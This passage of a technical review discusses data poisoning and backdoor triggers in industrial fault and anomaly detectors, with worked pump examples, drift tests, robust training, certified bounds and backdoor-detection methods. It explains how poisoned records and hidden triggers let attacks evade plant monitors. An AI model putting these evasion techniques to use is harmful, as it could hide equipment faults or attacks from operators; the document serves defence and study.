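The original training set was only as long as 10 poison sequences, so the attacker needed about six times that much data to hide the larger attack from the pair of detectors. This ratio may not hold in a plant, since the test used simple waves, one attack method and two attack sizes. The results also don't include how many extra false alarms the second detector would cause. Pairing an autoencoder with a convolutional network might work better, given the 70 failed transfers, but Kravchik and colleagues did not test an attacker who targeted both.

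Any such test should let the attacker react to the defence. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, note that attackers who adjust their poison as they watch a model learn can be much more powerful than those who must choose all of it in advance. They developed a way to calculate guaranteed limits on the damage an attacker who adapts can do.

None of these defences stops the model from shifting as it is retrained. Kravchik and colleagues found that, given unlimited time, their methods could make a detector accept almost any attack within the range of values the detector can output. Real drift would interfere with such a long poisoning campaign, and an operator might notice the campaign. Even so, a plant needs a limit on how far the model can shift that does not reset with each retraining.

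### A retraining procedure

New readings should first go into quarantine, a store that training software cannot read. While they wait there, the team can run its record checks, and slower evidence has time to arrive, such as the fitter's report that often provides the true label for a pump. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud and similar risk decisions, warns that when true labels arrive late, poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone detects it.

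The length of the quarantine should depend on how long faults take to develop. If the station's bearings usually take 10 weeks from the first rise in vibration to replacement, a 12-week quarantine lets the team remove the readings that led up to each repair. The drawback is that the model always lags at least 12 weeks behind the plant.

The team then trains a candidate model and compares its scores on recent readings with those of a frozen baseline, a model trained once on verified data and never updated. In the pump example, comparing the candidate only with its predecessor would show a difference of only 1% each month, which looks harmless.

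A moving reference is common in other fields. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) measures drift in loan data against the previous three years. That suits a lender who wants to follow the current market, but poison added slowly would become part of the reference.

The comparison needs a fixed limit on total change, and known faults are a good guide to setting it. The pump detector begins to miss a faulty reading of 52 amperes when its prediction reaches 47, which is 17.5% above the baseline. A limit of 5% leaves a wide margin. If the prediction rose by 1% a month, the team would block the fifth update, which would bring the total rise to 5.1%. The last approved model would predict about 41.6 amperes, so the faulty reading would still have an error of more than 10 amperes.

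Real drift will eventually reach the limit as well. The team should then measure the pump with an independent instrument, find the physical cause and, if the pump is healthy, create a new baseline. New baselines should be rare, and the team should record the reason for each one.

An average can hide a large change in one part of the plant, so the team should also state in advance what each update may alter. Usama and Qadir (2026) propose this for language models in *Where Did the Update Go?*. The developer declares a scope before training, then runs the new model alongside the old one on live inputs. Any changed decision outside the scope counts against the update. The test needs no labels, and adding the limits for successive updates gives a limit on total change over the model's lifetime.

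In one set of experiments with updates meant to change answers on one subject or policy, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers outside its scope, but accuracy on those inputs rose by 1.1 percentage points, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have approved it.

At the pumping station, the declared scope might be pump 2, which has a new impeller. The engineer would then count the readings from the other pumps where one model, old or new, raises an alarm and the other does not. If each monthly update is allowed to change up to 0.1% of those decisions, a year of updates could change up to 1.2%. The exact guarantee would not hold here, because it assumes independent samples, and pump readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical.

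**Replay of known faults.** A more serious weakness of live data as a test is that it contains almost no faults. A poisoned model could match the baseline on every reading for a year and still miss the next bearing failure. The team therefore has to run each candidate on the recorded faults in its trusted reference set and calculate recall separately for each fault. The set should include each fault's early stages.

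Old recordings may no longer match the plant. If the pump's normal current has risen from 40 to 41.5 amperes, an engineer can add the fault's 12-ampere increase to today's readings and check that the model flags 53.5 amperes. Kravchik and colleagues similarly built their test attacks by altering normal recordings. Replay covers only faults that somebody has recorded or thought to imitate, so the limit on total change is still necessary.

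Someone who did not prepare the update should approve it. The approver should run the replay test on a separate computer from a protected copy of the reference set, because an intruder on the training computer could falsify the results as easily as the data. The approver also needs to see recall for each fault, the total change since the baseline, and the team's reason for removing or restoring any record.

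The team should keep every released model together with its training file and the hashes of both. Going back one version is rarely enough after gradual poisoning. In the pump example, the month 17 model misses the fault, and the month 16 model catches it with an error of 5.1, barely above the threshold of 5. The team should return to a version from before the first suspect reading, which may be the frozen baseline.

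### Telling drift from poisoning

A sequential test looks for a small change that persists, by adding up evidence over time. The best-known example is CUSUM, the cumulative sum test, which dates from 1954. To detect a rise, it calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

where x_t is the new measurement, μ is its expected value and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The total S starts at zero, grows while measurements stay above μ + k, and triggers an alarm when it passes a limit h.

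Suppose an engineer applies this to the pump's average monthly current, with μ = 40, k = 0.2 and h = 2. Under the 1% attack, the averages are 40.40, 40.80, 41.21 and 41.62, which bring S to 0.20, 0.80, 1.82 and 3.24. The test raises an alarm in the fourth month, more than a year before the detector would begin to miss the fault.

The result depends on keeping μ fixed. If the engineer resets μ and S after each retraining, S reaches only about 0.3 in any month of the first two years, and the alarm never goes off. Automatic retraining often updates everything at once, so the team should store the test's settings with the frozen baseline.

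Any such test has a smallest change that it can detect reliably. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added false drift to the sensors of four simulated robots and monitored how well a model predicted their next readings. When the drift grew steadily, the monitors caught it quickly if its rate was above a sharp threshold and missed it otherwise. Larger prediction models did not change the threshold, but the monitors' settings changed it by roughly a factor of ten.

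None of the monitors Hong tried detected drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle, even when the drift was strong. In one fragile robot, drift often caused a fall before any monitor reacted. Hong did not test CUSUM, and each run lasted only 1,000 steps, so the boundaries do not apply to pumps. But plants have daily and yearly cycles in which false values could go unnoticed, so the result is still a reason to compare readings from the same hour and season.

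An attacker can also design poison to get past sequential tests. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, found that CUSUM-style screening failed to stop poison aimed at models that predict how a robot will move.

An alarm from a drift test is also weak evidence of an attack. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned continuously learning models that detect intrusions in networks of connected devices. One type of model triggered 13 drift alarms on clean data and 13 when 40% of the training labels were false. Another triggered none on clean data and 15 with the false labels.

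They also checked whether the alarms coincided with poisoned samples. In one test, random noise had altered 40% of the samples, but only 1 of 24 alarms matched an altered one. No alarms matched in the tests with false labels. Chance alone should have produced about ten matches in the noise test, so the low count may reflect how the researchers matched alarms to samples more than how the drift test performed. The similar numbers of alarms with and without poison are better evidence that an alarm cannot identify the cause.

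Some systems use a drift detector to choose which new samples people will inspect before retraining, which gives attackers a reason to deceive the detector too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied this in malware detection. Attacks that fooled the malware classifier did not always fool the drift detector, which worked differently. A plant could get a similar benefit by building its drift test separately from its diagnosis model, and by having people inspect a few randomly chosen records along with those the test flags.

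Physical evidence is more useful than the speed or shape of a change for judging whether a change in the readings is real. If a pump really draws more current, a clamp meter on its cable will show the increase, and the pump's power consumption should rise too. If a sensor was recalibrated, there should be a work order dated when its readings moved. If the clamp meter still shows 40 amperes while the historian shows 42, the sensor is faulty or somebody is falsifying its readings, and in either case the team should keep them out of training.

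The team can also record the model's error on each replayed fault after every update and track whether it rises or falls. Ordinary drift will usually increase some errors and reduce others. If the error for one critical fault falls steadily, for example from 12.0 to 11.6, 11.2 and 10.8, while the rest hardly change, the model is learning to treat that fault as normal. The cause may not be poisoning, since a slowly wearing pump produces the same pattern.

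The team can reject the update without settling that question. A model that is losing its ability to detect a critical fault should not go into service, whatever the cause. If the pump really draws 47 amperes at a flow where it used to draw 40, it needs an inspection before anyone trains the model to treat 47 as normal.

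## Measuring how much contamination a detector tolerates

Some false records will get past any screening, and the same records can severely degrade one detector while hardly affecting another. Before choosing a model, a team can measure each candidate's tolerance by deliberately contaminating a copy of the training data.

### A stress test

The team first sets aside a test set that stays unchanged, with normal operation and verified examples of each fault. It should split the records by event, so if the archive holds three bearing failures, one can supply the contamination and another can go into the test set. Records from a single failure are so alike that a random split would partly measure memorization of the training data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) found, in experiments that changed only the test set, that this kind of leakage makes models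 for bearing faults look better than they are.

The team then trains each candidate on clean data and counts the false alarms and the missed windows for each fault. Next, it adds bearing-fault records to a copy of the normal file in several amounts, retraining and repeating the test for each amount. For a classifier, the added records carry a false label. Each setting needs at least three runs with different random seeds, because a difference smaller than the spread between runs means little.

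Suppose the test set has 100 windows of bearing failure and 100 of a blocked strainer, and two detectors miss the following numbers.

| Bearing records added | Detector A, bearing | Detector A, strainer | Detector B, bearing | Detector B, strainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 1% | 85 | 11 | 17 | 20 |

Detector A is better on clean data and much worse on contaminated data. If the real file has 1% contamination of this kind with probability q, and is clean otherwise, A misses 4 + 81q bearing windows on average and B misses 15 + 2q. B therefore misses fewer on average when q is above 11/79, or about 14%. Nobody can estimate q precisely, but a team that has just found 40 people with access to the fault labels may well put it above 14%.

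The team should run the test once with the detection threshold set on clean data and once with it set on the contaminated file, as would happen in a real attack. It should also record how long before each failure the first alarm came, since a detector can miss many windows and still give enough warning.

A contamination test will give too reassuring a result unless the added records resemble the fault the detector is tested on. *COMET* (2026) presents a detector that compares readings with a stored bank of normal patterns, and tests it with synthetic anomalies in 5%, 10% and 25% of the training data. The detector remained robust on four of five datasets. But the anomalies were a mixture of isolated jumps, shifts and ramps, each in a fifth of the variables, so few of them would have looked like any particular anomaly in the test set. The detector also averages its score over several neighbours,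 which protects it from a few false entries but not from enough copies of an anomaly to make up all of those neighbours.

### Eleven detectors on the water treatment data

Ozbek and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind on industrial data. They trained eleven normal-only detectors on SWaT, each with three random seeds, and contaminated the training data in three ways. Two of these, described earlier, added attack records chosen either at random (random injection) or by closeness to normal operation (similarity-targeted injection). The third, feature noise, altered existing normal records by random amounts, with a standard deviation equal to 15% of each sensor's own. They applied each method at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10%, for twelve contaminated conditions and 429 training runs in all.

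The last column of the table gives each detector's F1 in its worst condition.

| Detector | What gives a reading a high anomaly score | F1, clean | Attacks missed, clean | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A neural network reconstructs a sequence of 30 readings badly | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| LOF | Training records are sparser around it than around its 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
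| ABOD | The angles between it and pairs of nearby records vary little | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | A neural network reconstructs the single reading badly | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| KNN | Its fifth-nearest training record is far away | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | It lies outside a boundary drawn around normal records | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| PCA | A few combinations of sensors reconstruct it badly | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
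| HBOS | Its values fall in rarely filled bars of each sensor's histogram | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | It is far from the large clusters of records | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation Forest | A few random cuts separate it from the other records | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| MCD | It is far from the centre of the most tightly grouped records | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

Random injection did the most damage at small budgets. At 1%, F1 fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF and from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD, similar to the drops reported earlier for KNN and the LSTM autoencoder. PCA lost at most 0.045 in F1 under any condition, and the one-class SVM at most 0.068. Feature noise changed very little, but the noise was mild and random, and a sensor that always read slightly high might do more harm.

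A detector that flagged every reading would score about 0.22, because 12.14% of the test readings are attacks. At their worst, LOF, ABOD and KNN scored no better than that. The share of missed attacks can mislead on its own, because it would be zero for a detector that flagged every reading.

### Why stability is not safety

Contamination did not reduce Isolation Forest's performance in any of the twelve conditions. This may be partly because each of its trees uses only 256 records, so at a 1% budget a tree would contain two or three false ones. But the detector missed 42% of the attacks even before contamination, so its stability is of little value to a plant.

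A detector's lowest F1 is a better guide than how far its F1 falls, and PCA has the highest minimum. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 264 for KNN. A full stress test with twelve conditions and three seeds would therefore take about a minute for PCA and more than two and a half hours for KNN.

Even so, the results do not show that PCA resists poisoning in general, because Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise their contamination against any detector. They also cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors.

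The same caution applies to the similarity-targeted records, which often did less harm than random ones at low budgets. The rule for choosing them doesn't depend on how each detector works, so an attacker who calculated the effect of each record might do far more harm.

The two neural networks had an advantage in this comparison. Ozbek and colleagues chose the final network designs partly by their F1 after 10% similarity-targeted injection, measured on separate validation data. The networks may therefore do better against that kind of contamination than a model chosen without it in mind.

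### Limits of the SWaT results

All these figures come from one dataset, and Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. They also show that many of its attacks are easy to detect. A score that measures only the overall size of a reading, with no trained model, reached an F1 of 0.782. That is higher than the worst-case result of every detector in the table, although Sarfraz and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. The score uses little from the training data beyond each sensor's range, so poisoning that data can do little to change it.

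An average over SWaT's attacks is also a poor measure of performance on most of them, because one attack lasted almost ten hours and, at one reading a second, accounts for well over half of the 54,621 attack records. A detector could stop detecting several short attacks with hardly any change in F1.

Few plants would have the clean, labelled data on which Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds. A harder problem is that the random split they used for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder can put neighbouring moments of one attack in both the training and the test data. The 1% budget adds about 2,770 attack records to the training data, or one for every 20 seconds of attack, so an attack record in the test data is on average about ten seconds from the nearest added one. LOF, KNN and ABOD trained on a sample of 50,000 records. If Ozbek and colleagues drew that sample after adding the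 poison, it contained about 500 of the added records, or one for every 110 seconds of attack. In an attack that lasts for hours, readings two minutes apart can still be nearly identical.

The random split therefore probably exaggerates the weakness of neighbour-based methods, though nobody has tested this directly. Results on clean data offer some support. With SWaT's standard split, which trains on an earlier period and tests on a later one, Sarfraz and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.833 for PCA and 0.782 for a nearest-neighbour detector. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training with contaminated data, reports 0.753 and 0.391 on the same split. In the random split the order is reversed, with KNN at 0.848 and PCA at 0.813. This suggests that neighbour-based detectors benefit from having nearby moments in the training data when those moments are normal, and so should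 suffer when they are attacks. The studies also differ in sampling and thresholds, and the gap between 0.782 and 0.391 shows that such choices can change the scores considerably.

The LSTM autoencoder results are inconclusive because the poison may have included some of the attack records the model had to detect. Ozbek and colleagues kept the data in time order and tested on the second half of the attack period. But they drew the poison from a random 70% of all the attack records, and they do not say that they excluded records from the test half.

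Neighbour-based detectors are still not safe. Five false records close enough to a fault will hide it from KNN, however an experimenter splits the data. Plant operators need to know whether last year's bearing failure is close enough to next year's to hide it, and a stress test that splits the data by event would show that.

### Robust statistics

A robust statistic changes little when a minority of the data is wrong. The simplest example is the median, the middle value in sorted order. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For bell-shaped data, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so multiplying it by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation.

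The earlier alarm had 1,000 normal readings with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and 100 false readings of 60 raised it from 56 to 61.3. Suppose the normal readings are bell-shaped. After the attack, the median of the 1,100 readings is the value below which 55% of the normal ones fall, or 50.25. Half of all the readings lie within 1.52 of it, so the MAD is 1.52 and the scaled MAD is 1.4826 × 1.52, or about 2.26. The alarm is then at

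50.25 + 3 × 2.26 ≈ 57.0

and it still catches the fault at 60.

| Readings of 60 added | Alarm from mean and standard deviation | Alarm from median and scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 100 | 61.3 | 57.0 |
| 200 | 64.1 | 58.2 |
| 300 | 66.0 | 59.7 |

The attacker now needs about 320 false readings to hide the fault, compared with 69 before. The alarm fails when only 24% of the enlarged file is false, although textbooks often say that a median withstands contamination of up to half the data. That limit is the point beyond which an attacker can move the median as far as they like.

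As with rare faults, false records that make up a small share of the whole file can be a majority of the records used to set a particular alarm. If a plant sets a separate alarm for pump start-ups using 50 genuine records, 60 false start-up records would outnumber them.

Alarm limits based on the median and the median absolute deviation work only when normal readings cluster around one value. If a pump is idle and draws no current 60% of the time, both are zero, and every reading from the running pump raises an alarm. The engineer has to calculate separate limits for when the pump is idle and when it is running. The median also gives no protection against poisoning that shifts most of the readings slightly, which can happen when a plant retrains on live data.

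Extending the idea to many sensors at once is harder. MCD does so by calculating its centre and spread from the most tightly grouped part of the data, but its F1 on SWaT still fell from 0.73 to 0.60. PCA's F1 fell less, although PCA has no such protection against outliers.

### Robust losses and their price

Training can limit the effect of false records through the loss, the function that turns each error into a penalty. With a squared loss, a record's pull on the model grows in proportion to its error. The Huber loss caps the pull once the error passes a limit β. With the Cauchy loss, the pull of an error s is

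β² × s / (β² + s²)

which shrinks again when the error is very large. If β = 1, a record with an error of 10 has a pull of 10 under the squared loss, 1 under Huber and about 0.1 under Cauchy.

*Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) used these losses to set the alarm thresholds of a detector for 200 household electricity meters. The detector flags meters that report false consumption, so this is evidence about theft rather than equipment faults. In the poisoned training data, 20 to 70% of the meters under-reported their consumption for three months.

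One study measured the money that an attacker could steal while staying just below the alarm threshold, on the grounds that an attacker who knows the threshold will never be detected. By this measure, the Cauchy loss did as well as or better than Huber and the ordinary losses at every poisoning strength plotted. A plant could similarly record the largest fault that each contaminated model would miss.

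On clean data, the version they propose, which also weights errors above and below the threshold differently, gave a false alarm every 45 days with the Cauchy loss. With Huber the figure was 364 days, the value they assign when there is only one false alarm. They recommend Huber because poisoning is rare. That makes sense for a utility that would have to investigate a whole neighbourhood after each alarm, but eight false alarms a year might be acceptable to protect the only pump that supplies a hospital.

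*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) found that anomalies in the training data made detection worse on GECCO, a set of water-quality measurements, and recommends trying other loss functions where a plant can't avoid these anomalies. On the datasets without training labels, however, the choice of loss function made little difference.

### Trimmed training

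Trimmed training goes further and gives the most suspicious records no weight. TRIM, the filter mentioned earlier, does this by repeatedly refitting a model to the records with the smallest errors. In the alarm example with 100 false readings, dropping the 10% of readings farthest from the median removes all the false ones and ten genuine ones. The alarm level calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the rest is about 55.8. Dropping only 2% would leave 78 false readings, enough to hide the fault.

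The team doesn't know the right percentage to trim, and trimming too much also does harm. If the file was clean, dropping 10% removes only genuine high and low readings. The alarm level falls to about 54.7, and healthy running causes between six and seven times as many false alarms. *RoCA* (2025) raises a different objection, that discarding suspicious records wastes information they may hold about anomalies. It argues for training the model on them as probable examples of abnormal behaviour.

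Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, try to avoid guessing the contamination percentage. Their method, Bopeto, trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds and measures how well it reconstructs each record after every round. Reconstruction quality should change more erratically for anomalies than for normal records, so Bopeto uses an Isolation Forest to find records with unusual patterns of change and deletes them.

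Bopeto kept at least 90% of the normal records and raised the F1 score of models trained afterwards by 11.2% on average. But it also deleted records from clean files, and it worked poorly when contamination was heavy. The tests covered network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images, but not plant sensor data. A plant that tries Bopeto should check whether the deleted records include all its start-ups.

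Zhang and colleagues tested CLEANet on SWaT. It reduces the weight of suspicious records instead of deleting them, and trains the network to keep them apart from normal ones. These two measures raised its F1 on SWaT from 0.770 to 0.801. Adding them to three other detectors raised F1 by 0.010 to 0.024.

These gains are small and do not measure resistance to poisoning, because Zhang and colleagues added no false records to the training file. Their printed formula also gives a lower weight to records that closely resemble their neighbours, which is the opposite of what the text describes, so anyone who implements it should check the sign. Even the intended rule could pass a hundred copies of one bearing failure, because it checks for isolated records and the copies closely resemble each other.

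### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no contamination within stated limits can change a result by more than a stated amount, whereas a stress test covers only the contamination that somebody thought to try. The bound is easy to calculate for a mean. If a sensor can only report values from 0 to 100, replacing 2 readings out of 100 can't move the mean by more than 2.

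*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends this to neural networks. Training adjusts each parameter in many small steps, and the method calculates the highest and lowest value the parameter could have after each step. Suppose each step averages the gradients from 100 records, each limited to between −1 and 1, and an attacker controls two of the records. Each false record can change the total by at most 2, so the average can be off by at most 0.04 in either direction. With a step size of 0.1, one step produces a range of possible parameter values 0.008 wide. After 100 steps the range is at least 0.8 wide, and usually wider because the parameter values are already uncertain when each later step begins.

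The bounds therefore loosen with longer training and tighten with larger batches, where two false records matter less. The method also assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, although no single set of false records could produce all of those worst cases. On a toy problem with 128 records and one false label, the fast version took about two seconds and gave a total spread of 339.7 across the parameters, while an exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave 15.3.

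Their only test on data from a physical meter used household electricity consumption and a small network with a single layer of 50 units. The bounds on the network's average error remained informative even when the attacker could alter 10,000 records, but only by a small fixed amount each. An anomaly-like poison sample differs from normal operation by far more than that amount. A bound on average error could also hold while the model missed every bearing failure.

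An older method, which Sosnin and colleagues used for comparison, splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. A false record affects only the model trained on its part. If 22 of 30 models vote for "worn bearing" and 8 for "normal", false records in six parts can't change the result, because the vote would still be at least 16 to 14. On handwritten digits, the older method gave stronger guarantees than the newer one, but it took 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training. It would suit common faults better than rare ones. A plant with 40 records of a failing bearing would have only one or two for each of 30 models, so few of the models would learn to recognise the fault.

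## Checking a trained model for hidden triggers

A stress test measures how a detector handles faults as the plant recorded them. It can't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor has little effect until its trigger appears in the live readings. A plant therefore needs other checks if it bought a finished model or trained its own on data it did not fully control.

### How a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

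Suppose a small model gives a vibration of v millimetres per second a fault score of v − 4 and raises an alarm when the score is above zero. Training on poisoned records has added a term that subtracts 10 from this score when the trigger is present.

| Vibration | Trigger | Fault score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Absent | −2 | No alarm |
| 7 | Absent | 3 | Alarm |
| 7 | Present | −7 | No alarm |

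If no test window contains the trigger, this model performs exactly as well as a clean one. A real neural network often loses a little accuracy when it learns the backdoor.

A trigger can be any pattern that the model can learn to recognise and that rarely occurs in ordinary operation, such as an odd value from one sensor or an unusual combination of equipment states. It need not have anything to do with the fault. *CEPA* (2024), a paper on reconstructing triggers, notes that using a backdoor takes much less computation than an evasion attack, in which the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem to find the change to the input.

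In the jet-engine study by Mitra and colleagues, the backdoored model's F1 for warning of imminent failure was 0.891 on unaltered data and 0.093 when the trigger was present. Using Krum to combine the updates raised F1 with the trigger to 0.802 but lowered it on unaltered data to 0.822.

This appears to be the published test closest to rotating machinery in a plant, but Mitra and colleagues did not check the trigger against readings from real engines. There seem to be no backdoor experiments on bearings, gearboxes or pumps, so nobody can say how large or visible a trigger in a vibration signal would have to be.

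### A backdoor in a water-network detector

In an early industrial example published in 2023, Walita and colleagues poisoned an autoencoder that monitors the simulated BATADAL water network through 43 signals, twelve of which report whether a pump or valve is on or off. In their main variants, the trigger was a combination of on-off states that never occurred in normal operation. The poisoned training records paired this combination with ordinary sensor readings, so the autoencoder learned to reconstruct records containing it. When the same combination appeared during an attack on the network, the reconstruction error could stay low despite the abnormal sensor readings.

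Over the 14 attacks in the dataset, the strongest variant reduced mean recall from 0.58 to 0.19. It hid two attacks completely, but the detector missed about two thirds of their records even without the backdoor. For two other attacks, recall stayed above 0.8. These figures come from the best runs. When Walita and colleagues repeated the strongest variant with ten random seeds on a separate set of attack records, recall ranged from 0.44 to 0.55, compared with 0.999 without the backdoor. The backdoor works, but an attacker could not count on it to hide a particular event.

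Ordinary poisoning can also hide attacks other than the one it was prepared for. Walita and colleagues took models that Kravchik's method had poisoned to hide one SWaT attack and tried six other attacks on each. The poison hid the other attack in 26 of 42 pairings.

Recall on the original, trigger-free test data fell from 0.597 to 0.465, so the detector lost more than a fifth of its detections. Accuracy fell only from 0.936 to 0.919, because most of the records were normal. An engineer who compared the two recall figures would have had good reason to investigate.

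A customer who receives only the backdoored model has no earlier figure to compare with 0.465, which could simply mean that the detector is mediocre. The customer can get a baseline by training a simple model, such as PCA, on its own verified data. If the vendor's neural network detects fewer known faults than the PCA model, the vendor should explain why.

**Unfamiliar equipment states.** Twelve on-off signals can form 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Walita and colleagues found 4,008 that never occurred in the training data, which leaves 88 that did. Software could store those 88 and flag any live record with a different combination, and this would catch every trigger of this kind. (The figure of 88 is a calculation from their counts. They neither propose nor test such a list.)

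The list must come from data that the attacker could not alter, because the poisoned file also contains the trigger. Searching that file for rare combinations would not help, because the trigger may not be rare. If 2% of the 48,107 training records carry it, it appears in about 962 records, while each genuine combination appears in about 536 on average. A historian backup from before the suspected tampering would be a better source. An engineer could also work out from the control logic which combinations should be possible.

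Such a list would also raise false alarms when the plant runs in a new way, such as with one pump removed for repair. In a larger plant this could happen constantly, since thirty on-off devices have more than a billion possible combinations. A separate list for each controller would be shorter, but it would miss combinations that are unusual only when the controllers are viewed together.

A list of equipment states also doesn't help against triggers in sensor values. Walita and colleagues tried one of these too. It was weaker, with recall on the separate attack records between 0.70 and 0.76 over ten seeds, but less visible, because recall on the original test data fell only to 0.552.

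The plant can also check whether the reported states are true. The attacker in this study falsifies the data that reaches the detector, so that data should differ from the controller's own record. If the detector's input shows that a pump is running, the pump should also be drawing current.

### A backdoor in a power-grid model

Jean and Kuniyilh give the most direct example in fault diagnosis. Their model matches each snapshot of the simulated 123-bus power feeder to the written fault description that fits best. A second neural network generates the trigger, and training keeps the change to the input small. Because the trigger can differ from one input to the next, a list of known trigger patterns would be of little use.

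This is clean-label poisoning, since the altered training records came from normal operation and kept their "normal" label. *BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) uses the same tactic against detectors that look for defects in images, and also assumes that the attacker controls the training.

Without the trigger, the backdoored model's accuracy is 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a clean model. If the test windows are independent, each model needs about 1,100 of them for this difference to exceed two standard errors. Even then, to tell the models apart, the engineer would need to know how much accuracy varies between training runs on clean data.

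Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack succeeds once 10% of the training records carry the trigger, and that it gets stronger as that share rises. They show this only in charts of the F1 score for each class, so there is no exact success rate to compare with other studies. An outsider would find it hard to insert that many records unnoticed, but someone who takes part in training, as their attacker does, would not.

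The evidence for misdirected repairs is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the tests had only two classes, fault and no fault, so they show that a trigger can hide a fault but give little evidence about whether it can send a crew to the wrong part of the grid. All the data came from a simulator, and Jean and Kuniyilh did not test any defence.

### Tests on the model's internal activity

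Most tests for backdoors come from research on images. Some examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its answer. A record with a trigger may get the same answer as a genuine normal record but produce different activations.

**Activation clustering.** The engineer runs every training record through the model, saves the activations, and sorts them by label. For each label, software divides the records into two groups with similar activations. A silhouette score then measures how separate the groups are. For one record it is

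(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to records in its own group and b the average distance to the other group. If a = 1 and b = 7, the score is 0.86, which suggests two distinct kinds of record under one label. If the software has merely cut one population in half, a might be 1 and b 1.5, for a score of 0.33.

The engineer then inspects the smaller group and, if it looks poisoned, removes it and retrains the model. Some of these groups will contain only clean data, because pump start-ups also differ from steady running. Walita and colleagues expect this test to suit their autoencoder, but they did not try it.

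*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for tabular data that makes it easier to see why a group is suspicious. The method calculates how much each input contributes to the model's answer, groups records with similar contributions, and compares each group with the largest one. Suppose a valve's state contributes 0.1 to the "normal" score in the largest group and 3.0 in a small one. The squared difference is 2.9², or 8.41, which puts the valve at the top of the list for inspection. If the same odd valve state recurs throughout the small group, the engineer has probably found either a trigger or a misleading pattern that the model learned from its data.

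Høyheim and colleagues tested this on a model that detects computer network intrusions, where it was enough for 1% of the records to contain the trigger. They could then remove the backdoor without retraining, by deleting the connections the trigger used. This may also delete connections that genuine records need, so a plant that tried it would have to replay its recorded faults through the model afterwards.

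Both clustering methods need data that contains the trigger. If a vendor delivers the model but keeps the poisoned training file, the customer doesn't have that data, which is a good reason to require that file in the contract.

**Spectral signatures.** This test finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. If 95 clean records average 0 and 5 poisoned ones average 10, the overall mean is 0.5, so a typical clean record scores 0.25 and a typical poisoned record scores 90.25. The engineer deletes the records with the highest scores and retrains the model. Genuine records of a rare fault can also score highly, so the earlier warnings about outlier filters apply.

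### Tests that change the input

Other tests treat the model as a black box and observe how its outputs change. They suit a customer who has no access to the training data.

Trigger reconstruction estimates, for each possible answer, the smallest single change that would make the model give that answer for many different inputs. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so the change for the attacker's chosen answer should be unusually small. Suppose the changes for 20 faults have a median size of 10 and a scaled median absolute deviation of 1.8, while the change for "normal" has a size of 1.5. That is nearly five deviations below the median and worth investigating.

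In a plant, the "normal" class may stand out even in a clean model, because many early faults already look almost normal. The engineer should therefore run the same test on a model trained with verified data and compare the results.

To check for a hidden trigger, software can make many altered copies of a window of live readings, for example by blending it with recorded windows, and run each copy through the model. The model's output should vary across copies of an ordinary window, but it may stay the same if the window contains a strong trigger. The output might also stay the same when the equipment is running very steadily, so this test can raise false alarms.

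**Transplanting the suspicious part.** Walita and colleagues describe a test for image models that finds the region that most influences the model's answer, copies it into images with known labels, and checks whether the model now gets them wrong. They think the test could identify their equipment-state triggers, if it works on such data at all. At a water plant, an engineer could copy the on-off states from a suspicious record into 100 recorded faults. An odd combination of states should make a healthy detector more likely to raise an alarm, so a drop from 90 detected faults to 10 would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

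None of these tests can prove that a model is clean. Walita and colleagues cite a review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), which found no defence that works against every type of backdoor. Høyheim and colleagues cite a stronger argument, that nobody can guarantee a model has no backdoors.

### Why sensor data makes detection harder

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted thirteen existing defences to models that forecast several time series at once, such as traffic flow at hundreds of road sensors. The attacks made a model produce the attacker's chosen forecast whenever the trigger appeared. The table gives results on the traffic data for the strongest attack tested, which altered 30% of the sensors. The last column shows how far the forecasts were from the attacker's, so higher is better.

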